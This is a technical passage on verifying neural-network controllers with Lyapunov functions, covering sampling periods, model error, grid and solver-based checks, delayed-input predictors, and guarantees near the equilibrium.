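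The previous section showed that the Euler error is at most L_c BT²/2, where B (written M there) is the highest speed of the state, so ‖F(x, u)‖ ≤ B, and L_c (written L_F there) is the Lipschitz constant of F in the state while the input is held. The first step of that derivation bounds the state's movement in one period by BT. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) also uses this bound.

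The network's next state is therefore within ε + L_c BT²/2 of the real one. Suppose V falls by Ta(x) in one step of the model, which is an average rate of a(x) per second. V also falls in the real system if Ta(x) > L_V(ε + L_c BT²/2). Dividing by T gives

a(x) > L_V (ε/T + L_c BT/2).

The term ε/T grows as the sampling period T gets shorter, because the same error can occur at every step and a shorter period means more steps per second. *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions* (2022) also multiplies a Lipschitz constant by a one-step error, for functions used to prove that a system stays in a safe set.

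### The best sampling period

The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, at

T = √(2ε/(L_c B)),

where the required rate is L_V √(2εL_c B). For L_c = 2, B = L_V = 1 and ε = 0.0001, the best period is 0.01 s.

| Sampling period T | Model error, ε/T | Euler error, L_c BT/2 | Required rate of decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
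| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

If V falls at a rate of 0.05, any sampling period between about 2 and 48 milliseconds satisfies the decrease condition. If it falls at 0.015, no period does, and the engineer needs a better model. The required rate at the best period is proportional to the square root of ε, so halving that rate takes a model four times as accurate. The exact choice of T matters less, since a period twice or half as long as the best one raises the required rate by only 25%.

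Without a fixed error, the sampling period T has only an upper limit. *Data-Driven Distributed Stability Certification for Power Systems via Input-State Trajectories* (2026) derives a certificate whose margin is proportional to T and whose sampling error is proportional to T². It recommends a period short enough to make T² much smaller than the margin.

A controller that makes V fall faster doesn't necessarily allow a longer sampling period, because it usually also moves the state faster, which increases B. *A Sliced Learning Framework for Online Disturbance Identification* (2025) notes that a very high convergence rate can reduce the longest allowable sampling period for a learned quadrotor controller.

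The bound B is also too pessimistic in most of the region. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) reduces a similar margin by using only constants that hold for states reachable within one period. As the previous section explained, the Euler error can also shrink in proportion to ‖x‖ near the target. *Regret Bounds for Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2020) bounds the movement within a short period in the same way. However, the term ε/T does not shrink near the target. If V falls at the rate ‖x‖ and the speed is also about ‖x‖, the check in the example passes down to a distance of about 0.01 from the target at T = 0.01, but only down to about 0.1 at T = 0.001.

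Fast sampling makes the proof harder, though the real system may work better. An error bound of 0.0001 per step allows for an unmodelled drift of 0.1 per second at T = 0.001, ten times as much as at T = 0.01. Sampling a physical system more often doesn't make it drift faster, so it is better to bound the error in the rate of change directly.

### Learning the rate of change

Suppose the network learns a rate F̂ with ‖F̂ − F‖ ≤ e, and the model is f̂ = x + TF̂. Then ε = eT, and the inequality becomes

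a(x) > L_V (e + L_c BT/2).

Shortening the period no longer raises the required rate. With e = 0.01, the required rate is still 0.020 at T = 0.01, but it falls to 0.011 at T = 0.001. The same network also works for other periods. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) proves that a learned rate can reproduce the real motion at any time step, provided the network approximates the slopes of F as well as its values.

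The engineer still has to obtain F̂ from data, most simply by dividing the measured displacement by the time between two measurements. If the displacement is off by up to ε and the measurements are T apart, the estimated rate is off by up to ε/T + L_c BT/2. The same trade-off therefore determines how often to measure, but the controller can run at a different period.

Sampling too rarely can produce a false Lyapunov function. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) searches for a formula for V and estimates its rate of change from differences between data points. With 5 points over 5 time units, the search returned a function that was not valid on the whole region. With 20 points, it returned a valid one but took longer.

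Whether a longer sampling period reduces model error depends on the method of estimation. *Discovering stochastic dynamical equations from biological time series data* (2022) estimates average rates of change from noisy series in two ways. When it averages the data in bins, the error first falls and then rises as the sampling interval grows. When it fits a formula with few terms, the shortest interval is usually best. *A Weak Penalty Neural ODE for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2025) filters noise by training on a weak form of the equations, which compares integrals over time instead of differences between neighbouring measurements. A limited data budget can also favour longer intervals. *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation* (2022) shows that closer measurements leave fewer trajectories, so the randomness of each one matters more.

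Writing the model as x + TF̂ doesn't by itself make ε proportional to T. Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues trained networks of this form on simulated robots and other mechanical systems (*Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, 2021). For most systems, the error of a half-second prediction was lowest at time steps between 1/100 and 1/40 of a second, and it rose at shorter and longer steps.

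*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the prediction error after H steps as roughly εLᴴ/(L − 1), where ε is the one-step error and L > 1 is the Lipschitz constant of the one-step map. L − 1 is roughly proportional to T, and Lᴴ depends mainly on the total time, so the error over half a second is roughly proportional to ε/T. If ε had been proportional to T, the prediction error would have levelled off at short steps. It rose instead, which suggests that the networks learned the state's rate of change less accurately there.

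Control depended on more than prediction accuracy. In a task where the controller has to catch a ball in a cup, Lutter and colleagues found that planning succeeded only with time steps of 1/25 to 1/20 of a second, although the prediction error at those steps was about ten times the error at 1/50 of a second.

Nhu, Son and Lin (2025), in *Time-Aware World Model for Adaptive Prediction and Control*, give the network T as an input and train it on a mixture of periods from 1 to 50 milliseconds. Multiplying the network's output by T made training fail on some tasks, so they multiply it by log₁₀ T + 5 instead, which is 2 at 1 millisecond and 3.7 at 50. The model performed well in their robot simulations, with a success rate of about 90% at 50 milliseconds on a tap-opening task. For a Lyapunov check, though, the logarithmic factor keeps most of the penalty for short periods. If the network's output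 has the same error at every period, reducing T from 50 milliseconds to 1 cuts ε by less than half, so ε/T grows 27-fold, whereas multiplying by T would have kept it constant.

### Adding the grid

The inequality above must hold at every state, but a computer tests it only at grid points. Let x be any state and x′ the nearest grid point, at most τ away. Let K be the Lipschitz constant of the model's rate F̂ under the policy. The two bounds below are also derived here.

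The method of Berkenkamp and colleagues bounds V at the next state and V at the current state separately. The next states differ by at most (1 + KT)τ, so these two bounds add up to L_V(2 + KT)τ. (Their constant L_Δ is at least as large.) Per second, this is

L_V (2/T + K) τ.

Because of the 2/T term, τ has to shrink in proportion to T, so the number of grid points grows like T⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of state variables. Making the sampling period ten times shorter multiplies the number of points by 100 for d = 2 and by a million for d = 6.

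This growth comes from bounding V at the next state and V at the current state separately. When T is short, the state hardly moves, so the two values rise and fall together between grid points and most of the variation cancels in their difference. Separate bounds ignore this cancellation. To bound the difference directly, we write the change in V as T times the dot product of F̂(x) and the average of ∇V along the straight line from x to x + TF̂(x). Let H be the Lipschitz constant of ∇V, and let B also bound the model's speed. Between x and x′, F̂ changes by at most Kτ and the average gradient by at most H(1 + KT/2)τ. The change in V therefore differs by at most T[L_V K + HB(1 + KT/2)]τ.

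Since the whole expression is proportional to T, dividing by T leaves no term that grows as T falls. The full requirement at each grid point is

a(x′) > L_V (ε/T + L_c BT/2) + [L_V K + HB(1 + KT/2)] τ.

Suppose K = 2, H = 1, the other constants keep their earlier values, and the grid may add 0.01 to the required rate. On the square [−1, 1]², the grid then needs the following numbers of points.

| Sampling period T | V bounded separately | Change in V bounded jointly |
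|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 million | 384,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 billion | 362,000 |
| 0.001 | 160 billion | 360,000 |

The joint bound requires a smooth V. If V = |x| and the state moves to the right at speed B, then in one step V falls by TB from x = −TB and rises by TB from x = 0. The change in V differs by 2TB between these two states, which are TB apart, so the Lipschitz constant of the change is at least 2 however short T is. Networks built from piecewise linear units have kinks like the one in |x| at 0. *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems* (2016) also treats the whole inequality as one function, and adds an allowance for jumps around each sample.

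K must also not grow as T falls. A network that predicts the next state directly may have small wiggles, and dividing by T turns them into steep slopes of F̂, which is another reason to learn the rate instead.

a(x) goes to zero near the target, so a uniform grid fine enough there is needlessly fine elsewhere. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) finds uneven sampling much more efficient for this reason. *Koopman–Lyapunov and Koopman–Riccati Controller Synthesis* (2026) makes the spacing proportional to the distance from the target.

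*Stability Analysis and Data-driven Verification via Recurrent Lyapunov Functions* (2026) arranges cells in m layers, each with cells three times as wide as those in the layer inside it. For d variables, this grid starts with about 3ᵈm cells, whereas a uniform grid needs about (R/r)ᵈ, where R is the radius of the region and r is the radius of the excluded neighbourhood of the target. With four variables and five layers, R/r is about 243, so the layered grid starts with roughly 400 cells and the uniform grid needs roughly 3.5 billion. The algorithm splits cells that fail, so the layered grid may end up with more cells.

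### Delayed inputs and predictor feedback

In many systems an input takes effect only after a delay D, for instance because it travels over a network, so the rate of change is F(x(t), u(t − D)). Even with continuous updates, the policy u = −2x stabilises dx/dt = x + u only for delays below about 0.60 seconds. Bhan, Krstić and Shi (2026) point out in *Predictor-Based Output-Feedback Control of Linear Systems* that a delay of a few milliseconds can destabilise sensitive systems.

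Predictor feedback compensates for the delay. The controller starts from the current state and simulates the system forward under the inputs it sent during the last D seconds to predict x(t + D). It then sends π(x(t + D)). If the prediction is exact, each input arrives when the system is in the state the input was computed for, so after the first D seconds the system behaves as if there were no delay.

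For nonlinear systems this simulation can be slow, so researchers train neural operators to replace it. These are neural networks that map functions to functions (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, *A Library for Learning Neural Operators*, 2026). Here the network takes the current state and the recent inputs, given as a function of time, and outputs a predicted trajectory. *Neural Operators for Predictor Feedback Control of Nonlinear Delay Systems* (2024) proved practical stability for such a predictor, but assumed that the controller measures the state continuously.

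*Sampling-Horizon Neural Operator Predictors for Nonlinear Control under Delayed Inputs* (Bhan, Quawas and colleagues, 2026) extends this to measurements taken at discrete times. T is then the time between measurements, during which the controller continues to apply π to the predicted state instead of holding its input constant.

### Regular and irregular measurements

When measurements are exactly T apart, one network predicts the whole trajectory that the controller needs until the next measurement. If the network is accurate to within ε, the predicted state is never off by more than ε.

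For irregular measurements, at most T apart, a network predicts only the state at the end of the delay. The controller then simulates dz/ds = F(z, π(z)) from that prediction until the next measurement arrives. An initial error ε may grow during this simulation. Let L_c now bound how fast F changes with the input as well as with the state. The distance between the predicted and the true trajectory then grows at a relative rate of at most L_c(1 + L_π), so after a time T the error is at most

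ε exp(L_c(1 + L_π)T).

Each new measurement restarts the prediction, so errors don't accumulate from one interval to the next. With L_c = 2 and L_π = 4, the factor is 1.6 at T = 0.05 and 2.7 at T = 0.1. Raising L_π to 49 increases the factor at T = 0.1 to about 22,000, so a steep policy makes the bound useless unless measurements are frequent.

The same stability theorem applies to both schemes, with this error bound. It assumes that π stabilises the system without delay and that small disturbances of the input have only small effects. If ε is below a threshold, the state and the recent inputs converge to a neighbourhood of zero whose size grows with the error bound. A smaller ε also enlarges the set of allowed starting states. Bhan and colleagues conclude that weaker conditions on sampling require a more accurate network to keep the guarantee.

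The error ε in the predicted state affects the system only through the policy. It changes the input by at most L_π ε and the rate of change by at most L_c L_π ε, so it acts like the error e in a learned rate. Neither bound therefore contains a term ε/T, and measuring more often never weakens this guarantee.

The exponential factor may exaggerate the difference between the schemes. For dx/dt = x + u with π = −2x, the bound allows the error to grow by 35% over 0.1 seconds, but the simulated loop is dz/ds = −z, so the error shrinks by 10%. As with L_Δ, the product of Lipschitz constants does not account for the policy's stabilising effect.

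In the scheme for regular measurements, the network also has to learn the simulation between measurements. The Lipschitz constant of that larger task may be higher by the same exponential factor, so reaching a given ε may take more data. This network has to be retrained whenever the policy changes, unlike the other network, whose target depends only on the system.

*Stabilization of nonlinear systems with unknown delays* (Bhan, Krstic and Shi, 2025) proves practical stability for an unknown delay, with a bound proportional to ε. If the controller must also estimate the input currently reaching the system, the result holds only for starting states in a limited region. For several inputs with different delays, *Delay compensation of multi-input distinct delay nonlinear systems via neural operators* (2025) gives a threshold for ε above which its theorem covers no starting states.

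### A simulated robot arm

Bhan and colleagues tested both schemes on a simulated xArm6, a robot arm with six joints. The state has 12 variables: the angle and velocity of each joint. The motor torques take effect after 0.2 seconds. The controller had to make the joints follow sine waves. Both networks were trained on 20,000 examples from an accurate numerical predictor and reached a validation error of 10⁻⁴.

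| Predictor | Time between measurements | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Network for regular measurements | 0.05 s | about 1 ms |
| Network for irregular measurements | random, 0.02 to 0.1 s | about 1 ms |
| Numerical predictor | random, 0.02 to 0.1 s | about 25 ms |

All three followed the reference, even with noise added to the measurements. The networks' speed matters because the numerical predictor takes 25 milliseconds, which is longer than the shortest interval between measurements, so it would sometimes finish after the next measurement had arrived. The comparison somewhat favours the networks, since the numerical predictor worked to a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and would have been faster with a looser one.

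The experiment doesn't measure the trade-off in the theorem. The two networks received measurements on different schedules, and the paper doesn't calculate L_c or L_π for the arm, so the size of the exponential factor is unknown. The theorem also assumes exact measurements, but a predictor can amplify a measurement error by up to max(1, DL_c) exp(DL_c), which is about 15 for D = 0.2 and L_c = 10.

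The paper suggests estimating ε from the network's test error, but an average error of 10⁻⁴ on test examples doesn't bound the largest error in the region.

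## Neural controllers checked by exact verifiers, and what is guaranteed near the equilibrium

The grid checks in earlier sections tested the decrease condition at finitely many states and used Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), Wu, Clark and colleagues instead give the condition to an optimisation solver. The solver covers every state in a region, and either finds one that violates the condition or proves that none does. Zhou and colleagues did something similar in continuous time, but Wu and colleagues work with the one-step map f, so their certificates apply to a controller that updates once per sampling period T. They assume that the engineer knows the equations for f.

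The solver does not check a small box around the equilibrium. What we can guarantee inside that box depends on how the errors behave as the state approaches the equilibrium.

### How a solver represents a neural network

V and π are both ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum y of its inputs and outputs z = max(0, y). The neuron is linear on either side of y = 0, so the only difficulty is tracking which side applies. A mixed-integer linear program can do this. It is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1.

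Suppose y always lies between −2 and 3. In the encoding that Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, use, the neuron becomes four inequalities with one binary variable b:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ y + 2(1 − b), z ≤ 3b.

The encoding is exact because the inequalities force z = y and y ≥ 0 when b = 1, and z = 0 and y ≤ 0 when b = 0.

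The bounds −2 and 3 must be correct. If y reached 4 at some state, the inequalities would have no solution there, and the solver could miss a violation. Wu and colleagues calculate valid bounds by passing the range of possible inputs through the network layer by layer. Tighter bounds also save time, because the solver can rule out more combinations of binary variables early.

The solver then searches for a state x outside the inner box, but inside the region, at which

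V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≥ −ζ,

where ζ is a small positive number. If no such state exists, V falls by more than ζ everywhere it was supposed to. The program contains two copies of V, one for the current state and one for the next, and both depend on the same x. The solver therefore takes account of the cancellation that a product of Lipschitz constants ignores. For the scalar loop 0.5x with V = |x|, it would find the true decrease of 0.5|x| without the constant L_Δ = 3.04 that the grid check needed.

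### Nonlinear dynamics on boxes

The map f is usually not piecewise linear, so Wu and colleagues divide the region into boxes. On each box they replace f with linear lower and upper bounds, and allow the next state to be anywhere between them.

The simplest bounds on f start from its value at a corner of the box and rise or fall at the steepest slope allowed by its Lipschitz constant. This step therefore still needs a Lipschitz constant for f, though no longer for V or π. Where f curves in only one direction, a chord and a tangent give much tighter bounds. With T = 0.05, for example, gravity contributes about 0.98 sin θ to the pendulum's next velocity, where θ is the angle. On an interval 0.1 radians wide, the Lipschitz bounds are up to 0.2 apart, while a chord and a tangent at the midpoint stay within about 0.0012 of each other.

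If the solver reports a violation, the algorithm tests that state with the true f. If the violation is a false alarm, the bounds were too loose, and the algorithm splits that box. It therefore uses small boxes only where the bounds on larger ones are too loose.

The same construction can cover model error. If the true next state is within ε of the model's, we can move the lower bound down by ε and the upper bound up by ε. The solver then searches for the worst combination of state and error, so the margin L_V ε is unnecessary. In the first section's example with f̂ = 0.8x, this would lower the threshold for passing from 0.53 to the unavoidable 0.25. V is quadratic in that example, so the check would need a solver that accepts quadratic terms. Wu and colleagues don't include such an error in their checks.

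### Training with two kinds of counterexample

Running the solver after every training step would be too slow. Wu and colleagues therefore look for violations mainly by gradient search, which starts from random states and repeatedly moves each one in the direction that increases the violation. The search is fast but can miss violations, so it can't prove that there are none.

The training loop works as follows:

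1. Start π from a linear-quadratic regulator or a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and fit an initial V to it.
2. Find violations by gradient search and add them to a buffer of training states.
3. Adjust V and π together to reduce the violations, and repeat the search many times.
4. Run the solver. If it finds a violation, keep that state in the training set permanently and return to step 2.
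5. Stop when the solver proves that no violation remains.

The loop may never reach step 5, but if it does, the conditions hold for the model at every state checked.

Wu and colleagues still have to find a sublevel set that the state cannot leave. In continuous time, the smallest value of V on the edge of the region would be a safe level, because a trajectory has to cross the edge to get out. In discrete time, the state can jump over the edge and land where V is low, so the solver first bounds how far the state can jump and then minimises V over everything between the edge and that distance. Any level c below this minimum is safe for states outside the inner box.

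### Results on four systems

The four test systems are a pendulum with the same mass and length as in earlier sections, a vehicle that follows a circular path, a cart that balances a pole, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. All are simulated, with T = 0.05 seconds. The inner box extends 0.1 from the target in every coordinate. The figures below are averages over runs, except the cart-pole time, which is an upper limit.

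| | Pendulum | Path tracking | Cart-pole | Planar drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Range checked in each coordinate | ±12 | ±3 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Run time | 8 s | 14 s | 1.6 h | 13 h |
| Size of the certified region | 61 | 9 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
| Share of the checked region | 11% | 25% | 0.13% | 0.017% |

The path-tracking column is for the version that starts from reinforcement learning, which took another 155 seconds. Every run on all four systems produced a certificate. For the pendulum with the same torque limit, the method of Zhou and colleagues took 821 seconds on average and succeeded in 30% of runs. For the cart-pole and the drone, none of the methods that Wu and colleagues compared produced a certificate within the time limits of 2 and 24 hours. The results aren't fully comparable, since the competing neural methods were designed for continuous time.

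Most of the speed comes from the gradient search. When Wu and colleagues used only the solver to find counterexamples, the pendulum example took more than 300 seconds, and the success rate for path tracking fell to 10%.

The certified regions for the two larger systems are small. If the sizes in the table are volumes, a cube with the same volume as the certified region would extend 0.19 from the target in each coordinate for the cart-pole and 0.24 for the drone. Both are only about twice the 0.1 that the check leaves out. The method therefore works in six dimensions, but it proves little about states far from the target.

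The certificates also apply only to the discretised models. If the pendulum model is a single Euler step, we can estimate its error under the linear controller from which training starts. From an angle of 0.1 radians and a velocity of 0.1 radians per second, the model gives a next velocity of −0.209, whereas the real value is −0.189. This controller stabilises the sampled pendulum near the upright position under both the Euler model and the real dynamics. But the check doesn't explicitly allow for the model's error, so it doesn't prove that the trained network also stabilises the real pendulum.

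### Bound propagation

Every neuron whose input can take either sign adds a binary variable. In the experiments of Schwan and colleagues, solve time grew exponentially with the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer. Bound propagation covers all the states in a box with less computation. It calculates limits on each layer's output from limits on its input, and continues until it has limits on the quantity that must be negative.

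The simplest limits are intervals, which can be very loose. For the loop 0.5x with V = |x| again, if the state is between 0.5 and 1, the current value of V is between 0.5 and 1 and the next value is between 0.25 and 0.5. From these intervals alone, we can conclude that V does not rise, but not that it falls, although the true decrease is at least 0.25. If we split the range of states at 0.75, the intervals prove a decrease of at least 0.125 on the lower half and at least 0.25 on the upper half.

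Linear limits are better because they track how both values depend on x. On this box they give the change in V as exactly −0.5x. For a neuron with y between −2 and 3, the upper limit is the line z ≤ 0.6(y + 2). The four inequalities of the mixed-integer encoding give the same line if b may take any value between 0 and 1. Both approaches therefore start from a similar approximation and remove its looseness by splitting the problem into cases. A mixed-integer solver typically solves a linear program for each case, while bound propagation mostly needs matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for many boxes at once.

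Li and colleagues built their control software around the verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with such splitting. Wu and colleagues also use α,β-CROWN, but only during training, to calculate a lower bound on V over the region and penalise the network if that bound is negative. They use the mixed-integer solver for the final proof.

### Comparing a network with a controller that works

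An existing stabilising controller may be too slow for the hardware. Model predictive control, for example, solves an optimisation problem at every update to plan the next inputs, then applies only the first. A network can learn to imitate it. Schwan and colleagues report that an inexpensive microcontroller evaluated such a network in at most 27.5 microseconds, for a power converter that updates 10,000 times a second.

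For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the slow controller also has an exact mixed-integer encoding, so a solver can calculate the largest gap between the slow controller's output and the network's over the whole region. If the slow controller tolerates input disturbances larger than this gap, part of its guarantee also holds for the network. In a second design for the converter, the slow controller tolerated disturbances of up to 0.1 and the largest gap was 0.073, so the state converges to a known neighbourhood of the target under the network's control.

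Convergence to the target itself is harder to prove from the gap. Schwan and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one by Fabiani and Goulart, using a double integrator with limited force and networks of various sizes. The earlier method has two requirements:

- If the largest gap is below 0.1673, the state converges to a neighbourhood of the target. The larger networks met this requirement.
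- If the largest gap is below 0.0010 and the gap has a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436 near the target, the state converges to the target. No network had a small enough gap, and the Lipschitz constants were generally orders of magnitude too large.

An error can be small and still have steep slopes. For example, the error 0.01 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, but its Lipschitz constant is 1. Trained networks often have errors of this kind because training penalises the size of the error and not its slope.

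The Lipschitz condition is also stronger than necessary. Near the target, the gap should be small compared with |x|, but it can oscillate. For |x| ≤ 1, the gap 0.02x sin(50x) is at most 0.02|x| in magnitude, although its slope reaches almost 1. Such a gap can be harmless even though its Lipschitz constant is more than 20 times the limit of 0.0436.

Schwan and colleagues avoid the problem by checking the decrease directly. They take V to be the optimal cost of the slow controller, and require that

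V(f(x, π(x))) ≤ V(x) − a‖x‖²

for some a > 0. The margin a‖x‖² goes to zero at the target, so the condition can hold arbitrarily close to it. This check proved convergence for most of the networks, including small ones for which the earlier method could not even prove convergence to a neighbourhood. It failed for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, which Schwan and colleagues attribute to chance in training.

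The direct check requires solving a mixed-integer program with a quadratic objective, which is generally harder than solving one with a linear objective. It also applies only to linear systems, although the policy may be nonlinear. Schwan and colleagues point out that the amount of computation does not depend directly on the number of state variables. For the nonlinear systems of Wu and colleagues, more state variables also mean more boxes.

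### Why a fixed margin fails near the target

V cannot be negative, so a check that requires V to fall by ζ must fail wherever V is below ζ.

When the bound on the model error is constant, this failure is partly due to the behaviour of the real system. In the scalar example, a model 0.5x with an error of up to ε allows the real system to be x⁺ = 0.5x + ε, where x⁺ is the next state. This system settles at 2ε instead of 0.

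In Wu and colleagues' experiments, f is known and ε is zero, so the excluded box has a different cause. A solver can't confirm convergence to the target with a fixed ζ, although the controller may well converge. In such cases, a different condition near the target can restore the full convergence guarantee.

A fixed margin can also fail at the outer edge of the region. *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2023) trains V so that its sublevel sets nearly fill the set of states that converge to the target. One of its examples is dx/dt = −x + x³, for which every state between −1 and 1 converges to zero. A suitable function is V = x², which changes at the rate −2x²(1 − x²). This rate is zero at x = 0 and x = ±1. If the check requires V to fall at a rate of at least 0.02, it passes only for |x| between about 0.101 and 0.995.

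### What practical stability requires

If V falls by at least ζ at each step from every state in the certified region outside an inner set, the state must reach the inner set within c/ζ steps, rounded up, because V starts at c or less and cannot fall below zero. This condition does not constrain how the state behaves after it reaches the inner set.

Suppose x⁺ = 0.5x for |x| ≥ 0.1, but a steep policy gives x⁺ = 30x for |x| ≤ 0.05, with a continuous transition in between. With V = |x|, the decrease condition holds at every state with |x| between 0.1 and 1. But a state at 0.05 jumps to 1.5, which is beyond the range where the condition was checked.

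The fix is to prove that every step from the inner set leads to a state with V ≤ c′, where c′ ≤ c. The system is then practically stable. After such a step, the state stays in the smaller sublevel set V ≤ c′, because V falls at each step from outside the inner set and is at most c′ after each step from inside it.

Wu and colleagues bound c′ with Lipschitz constants. Let r be the half-width of the inner box, and suppose that the policy gives the correct input at the target. Measuring distances by the largest coordinate, one step from the box leads to a state within

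L_f · max(1, L_π) · r

of the target, and V there is at most L_V times this distance. The product must be below c.

They expect such a condition to be easy to satisfy if the region is large compared with the inner box. For the pendulum, the region is 120 times as wide as the box. With the initial linear controller and an Euler model, the formula allows a jump to at most 0.94, well within the range of ±12. For the cart-pole, the region is only ten times as wide. With L_π of about 48 for the initial controller and L_f of at least 1.59 for the Euler model, the formula allows jumps of 7.7, far outside the range of ±1. Training may change these constants, but they would have to shrink a lot for the formula to help.

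The formula is again too pessimistic, because it ignores the stabilising effect of the policy. Calculating the next state directly from the linearised cart-pole gives a distance of at most 0.34. This is inside the checked range but may be outside the certified region, which is about the size of a cube that extends 0.19 in each direction. The mixed-integer solver could check this by maximising V(f(x, π(x))) over the inner box and comparing the result with c.

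Wu and colleagues also prove that the final neighbourhood can be made as small as desired by shrinking the inner box. Their proof keeps V and π fixed while r goes to zero, so the same pair must pass the check for every smaller box, and a certificate for r = 0.1 does not by itself cover r = 0.01. If the engineer has to retrain the networks for each r, their Lipschitz constants may grow and offset the benefit of a smaller box.

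### Errors proportional to the distance from the target

Whether we can prove convergence can depend on how we bound the model error. Take the system x⁺ = 0.5x + x² and the model f̂ = 0.5x. On the interval |x| ≤ 0.1, the error x² is at most 0.01. With only this constant bound, we can't rule out that the state comes to rest at 0.02. But the error there is also at most 0.1|x|, so |x| shrinks to at most 0.6 times its size at each step and the state converges to zero.

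If V falls by at least a|x| in the model and the model error is at most κ|x|, V also falls in the real system whenever κ is below a/L_V, where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V. The argument is the same as for the Euler error near the target.

The model must be exact at the target. Removing a network's bias terms achieves this when the target and its input are both zero, provided the real system has its equilibrium exactly there. If a robot arm carries an unknown load, the input that holds it still differs slightly from the one in the model. The model's error at the target is then nonzero, and the arm comes to rest a small distance away unless the controller corrects for the load.

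The Lipschitz constant of the model error is a valid choice for κ, but such a constant can be large for a trained network, as the double integrator results of Schwan and colleagues show. For two known functions, a solver can instead check directly that their difference stays below κ|x|. If f is unknown, the engineer needs prior knowledge to find κ, as with the Lipschitz constants in the section on controllers known only from data.

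### Samples that become denser towards the target

A grid with constant radius τ has the same weakness as a constant model error, because the margin L_Δ τ does not shrink near the target. *Koopman–Lyapunov and Koopman–Riccati Controller Synthesis* avoids this by requiring a sample within ρ|x| of every state x, with ρ fixed.

For example, in the scalar loop 0.5x with V = |x| and an exact model, the change in V differs by at most 3.04ρ|x| between a state and its nearest sample, and V falls by at least 0.5(1 − ρ)|x| at the sample. Both bounds are proportional to |x|, so any ρ below about 0.14 passes the check at every distance from the target. About 50 samples on each side cover the states from 1 down to one millionth, while a uniform grid that passes the check down to the same distance needs about three million on each side.

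In several dimensions, the paper starts with a random sample of a ball and adds copies of the sample shrunk by factors of 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a ball of radius 1, the resulting ρ is twice the largest distance from any point of the ball to the original sample. Adding only the target to the sample is not enough, because this gives ρ = 1.

The paper works in continuous time and requires V to fall at a rate of at least q(x), where q(x) ≥ a|x|². It proves that the violation between samples is at most a constant times |x|², and that this constant shrinks with ρ. If a is large enough compared with this constant, V still falls at almost the required rate at every state. The argument depends on smoothness and on V growing like |x|² near the target, so it would not automatically apply to a generic neural network.

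Covering every state up to the target would take infinitely many shrunken copies, so the paper stops where the inequality is smaller than the computer's numerical precision. This is sensible in practice but leaves a tiny ball around the target without a proof.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the closed loop is exponentially stable in the infinite-dimensional space the method uses to represent the system. The sampled inequality does not guarantee this stability, and the paper leaves open how to enforce it with finite data. The sampling result is useful on its own, but the full theorem assumes much of the stability an engineer would want to prove.

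### A separate proof near the target

The remaining option is to use a different argument inside the inner set. For their second converter design, Schwan and colleagues switch from the network to a linear controller once the state enters the known neighbourhood. The system is linear and the neighbourhood is invariant under this controller, so the state stays there and converges to the target. The network only has to bring the state to the neighbourhood, and its largest gap of 0.073 is small enough to guarantee that it does.

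If the network must remain in control, we can linearise the closed loop at the target, as the work on known basis functions did with a quadratic V. Liu and colleagues propose conditions that a solver can verify both near the target and further out. Requiring only V = 0 at the target may not give V a useful shape around it, so when the target is exponentially stable, they also train V to stay between two multiples of ‖x‖² nearby.

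A ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, so a linearisation at the target may not exist. But if V and π have no bias terms, doubling the state doubles their outputs, and this scaling makes another local proof possible. Wu and colleagues don't use the scaling this way, but they do use a V without biases for the cart-pole and the drone, and suggest the same for policies whose input at the target is zero.

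Let A and B be the matrices of f linearised at the target. Suppose a solver proves that

V(Ax + Bπ(x)) ≤ V(x) − a‖x‖

on the surface of a box around the target. Both sides scale with x, so the inequality also holds at every state inside the box, however close to the target. If the linearisation differs from the real f by at most C‖x‖², then V falls in the real system wherever 0 < ‖x‖ < a/(L_V C).

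For x⁺ = 0.5x + x² with V = |x|, the constants are a = 0.5, C = 1 and L_V = 1, so V decreases whenever 0 < |x| < 0.5. If this neighbourhood contains the inner box and every state that can follow from it, a sublevel set of V that contains the box and fits inside the neighbourhood can join the two proofs. The state then converges to the target itself.

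## Reinforcement learning policies certified over several steps

Wu and colleagues train V from scratch together with the controller. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already learn the policy's value function, which can serve as a candidate for V. Long and colleagues add a learned correction to this function and require V to fall on average over several steps, not at every step. This makes it easier to certify policies that must move the system away from the target before it can reach it. But the check then depends on predictions several steps ahead, and model error can compound over those steps.

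### Why the value function almost works

Let r(x) be the cost of the present step under the policy, and x⁺ the next state. With discount factor γ, the value function satisfies

V(x) = r(x) + γV(x⁺).

Solving for V(x⁺) and subtracting V(x) gives

V(x⁺) − V(x) = ((1 − γ)V(x) − r(x))/γ.

So V falls only where r exceeds (1 − γ)V (see the first section). It can rise when a step with small r comes before steps with larger r. Suppose r is 1 at the next step, 4 at the one after and 0 from then on, with γ = 0.7. V rises from 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8 to 4 after one step, then falls to 0 after two. Without discounting, it would fall from 5 to 4 to 0.

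Since costs are never negative, V can grow by a factor of at most 1/γ per step, or about 1% growth for γ = 0.99. De Brusse and colleagues make the same point for linear systems, where the value function proves stability only for a modified closed loop in which every next state is multiplied by √γ.

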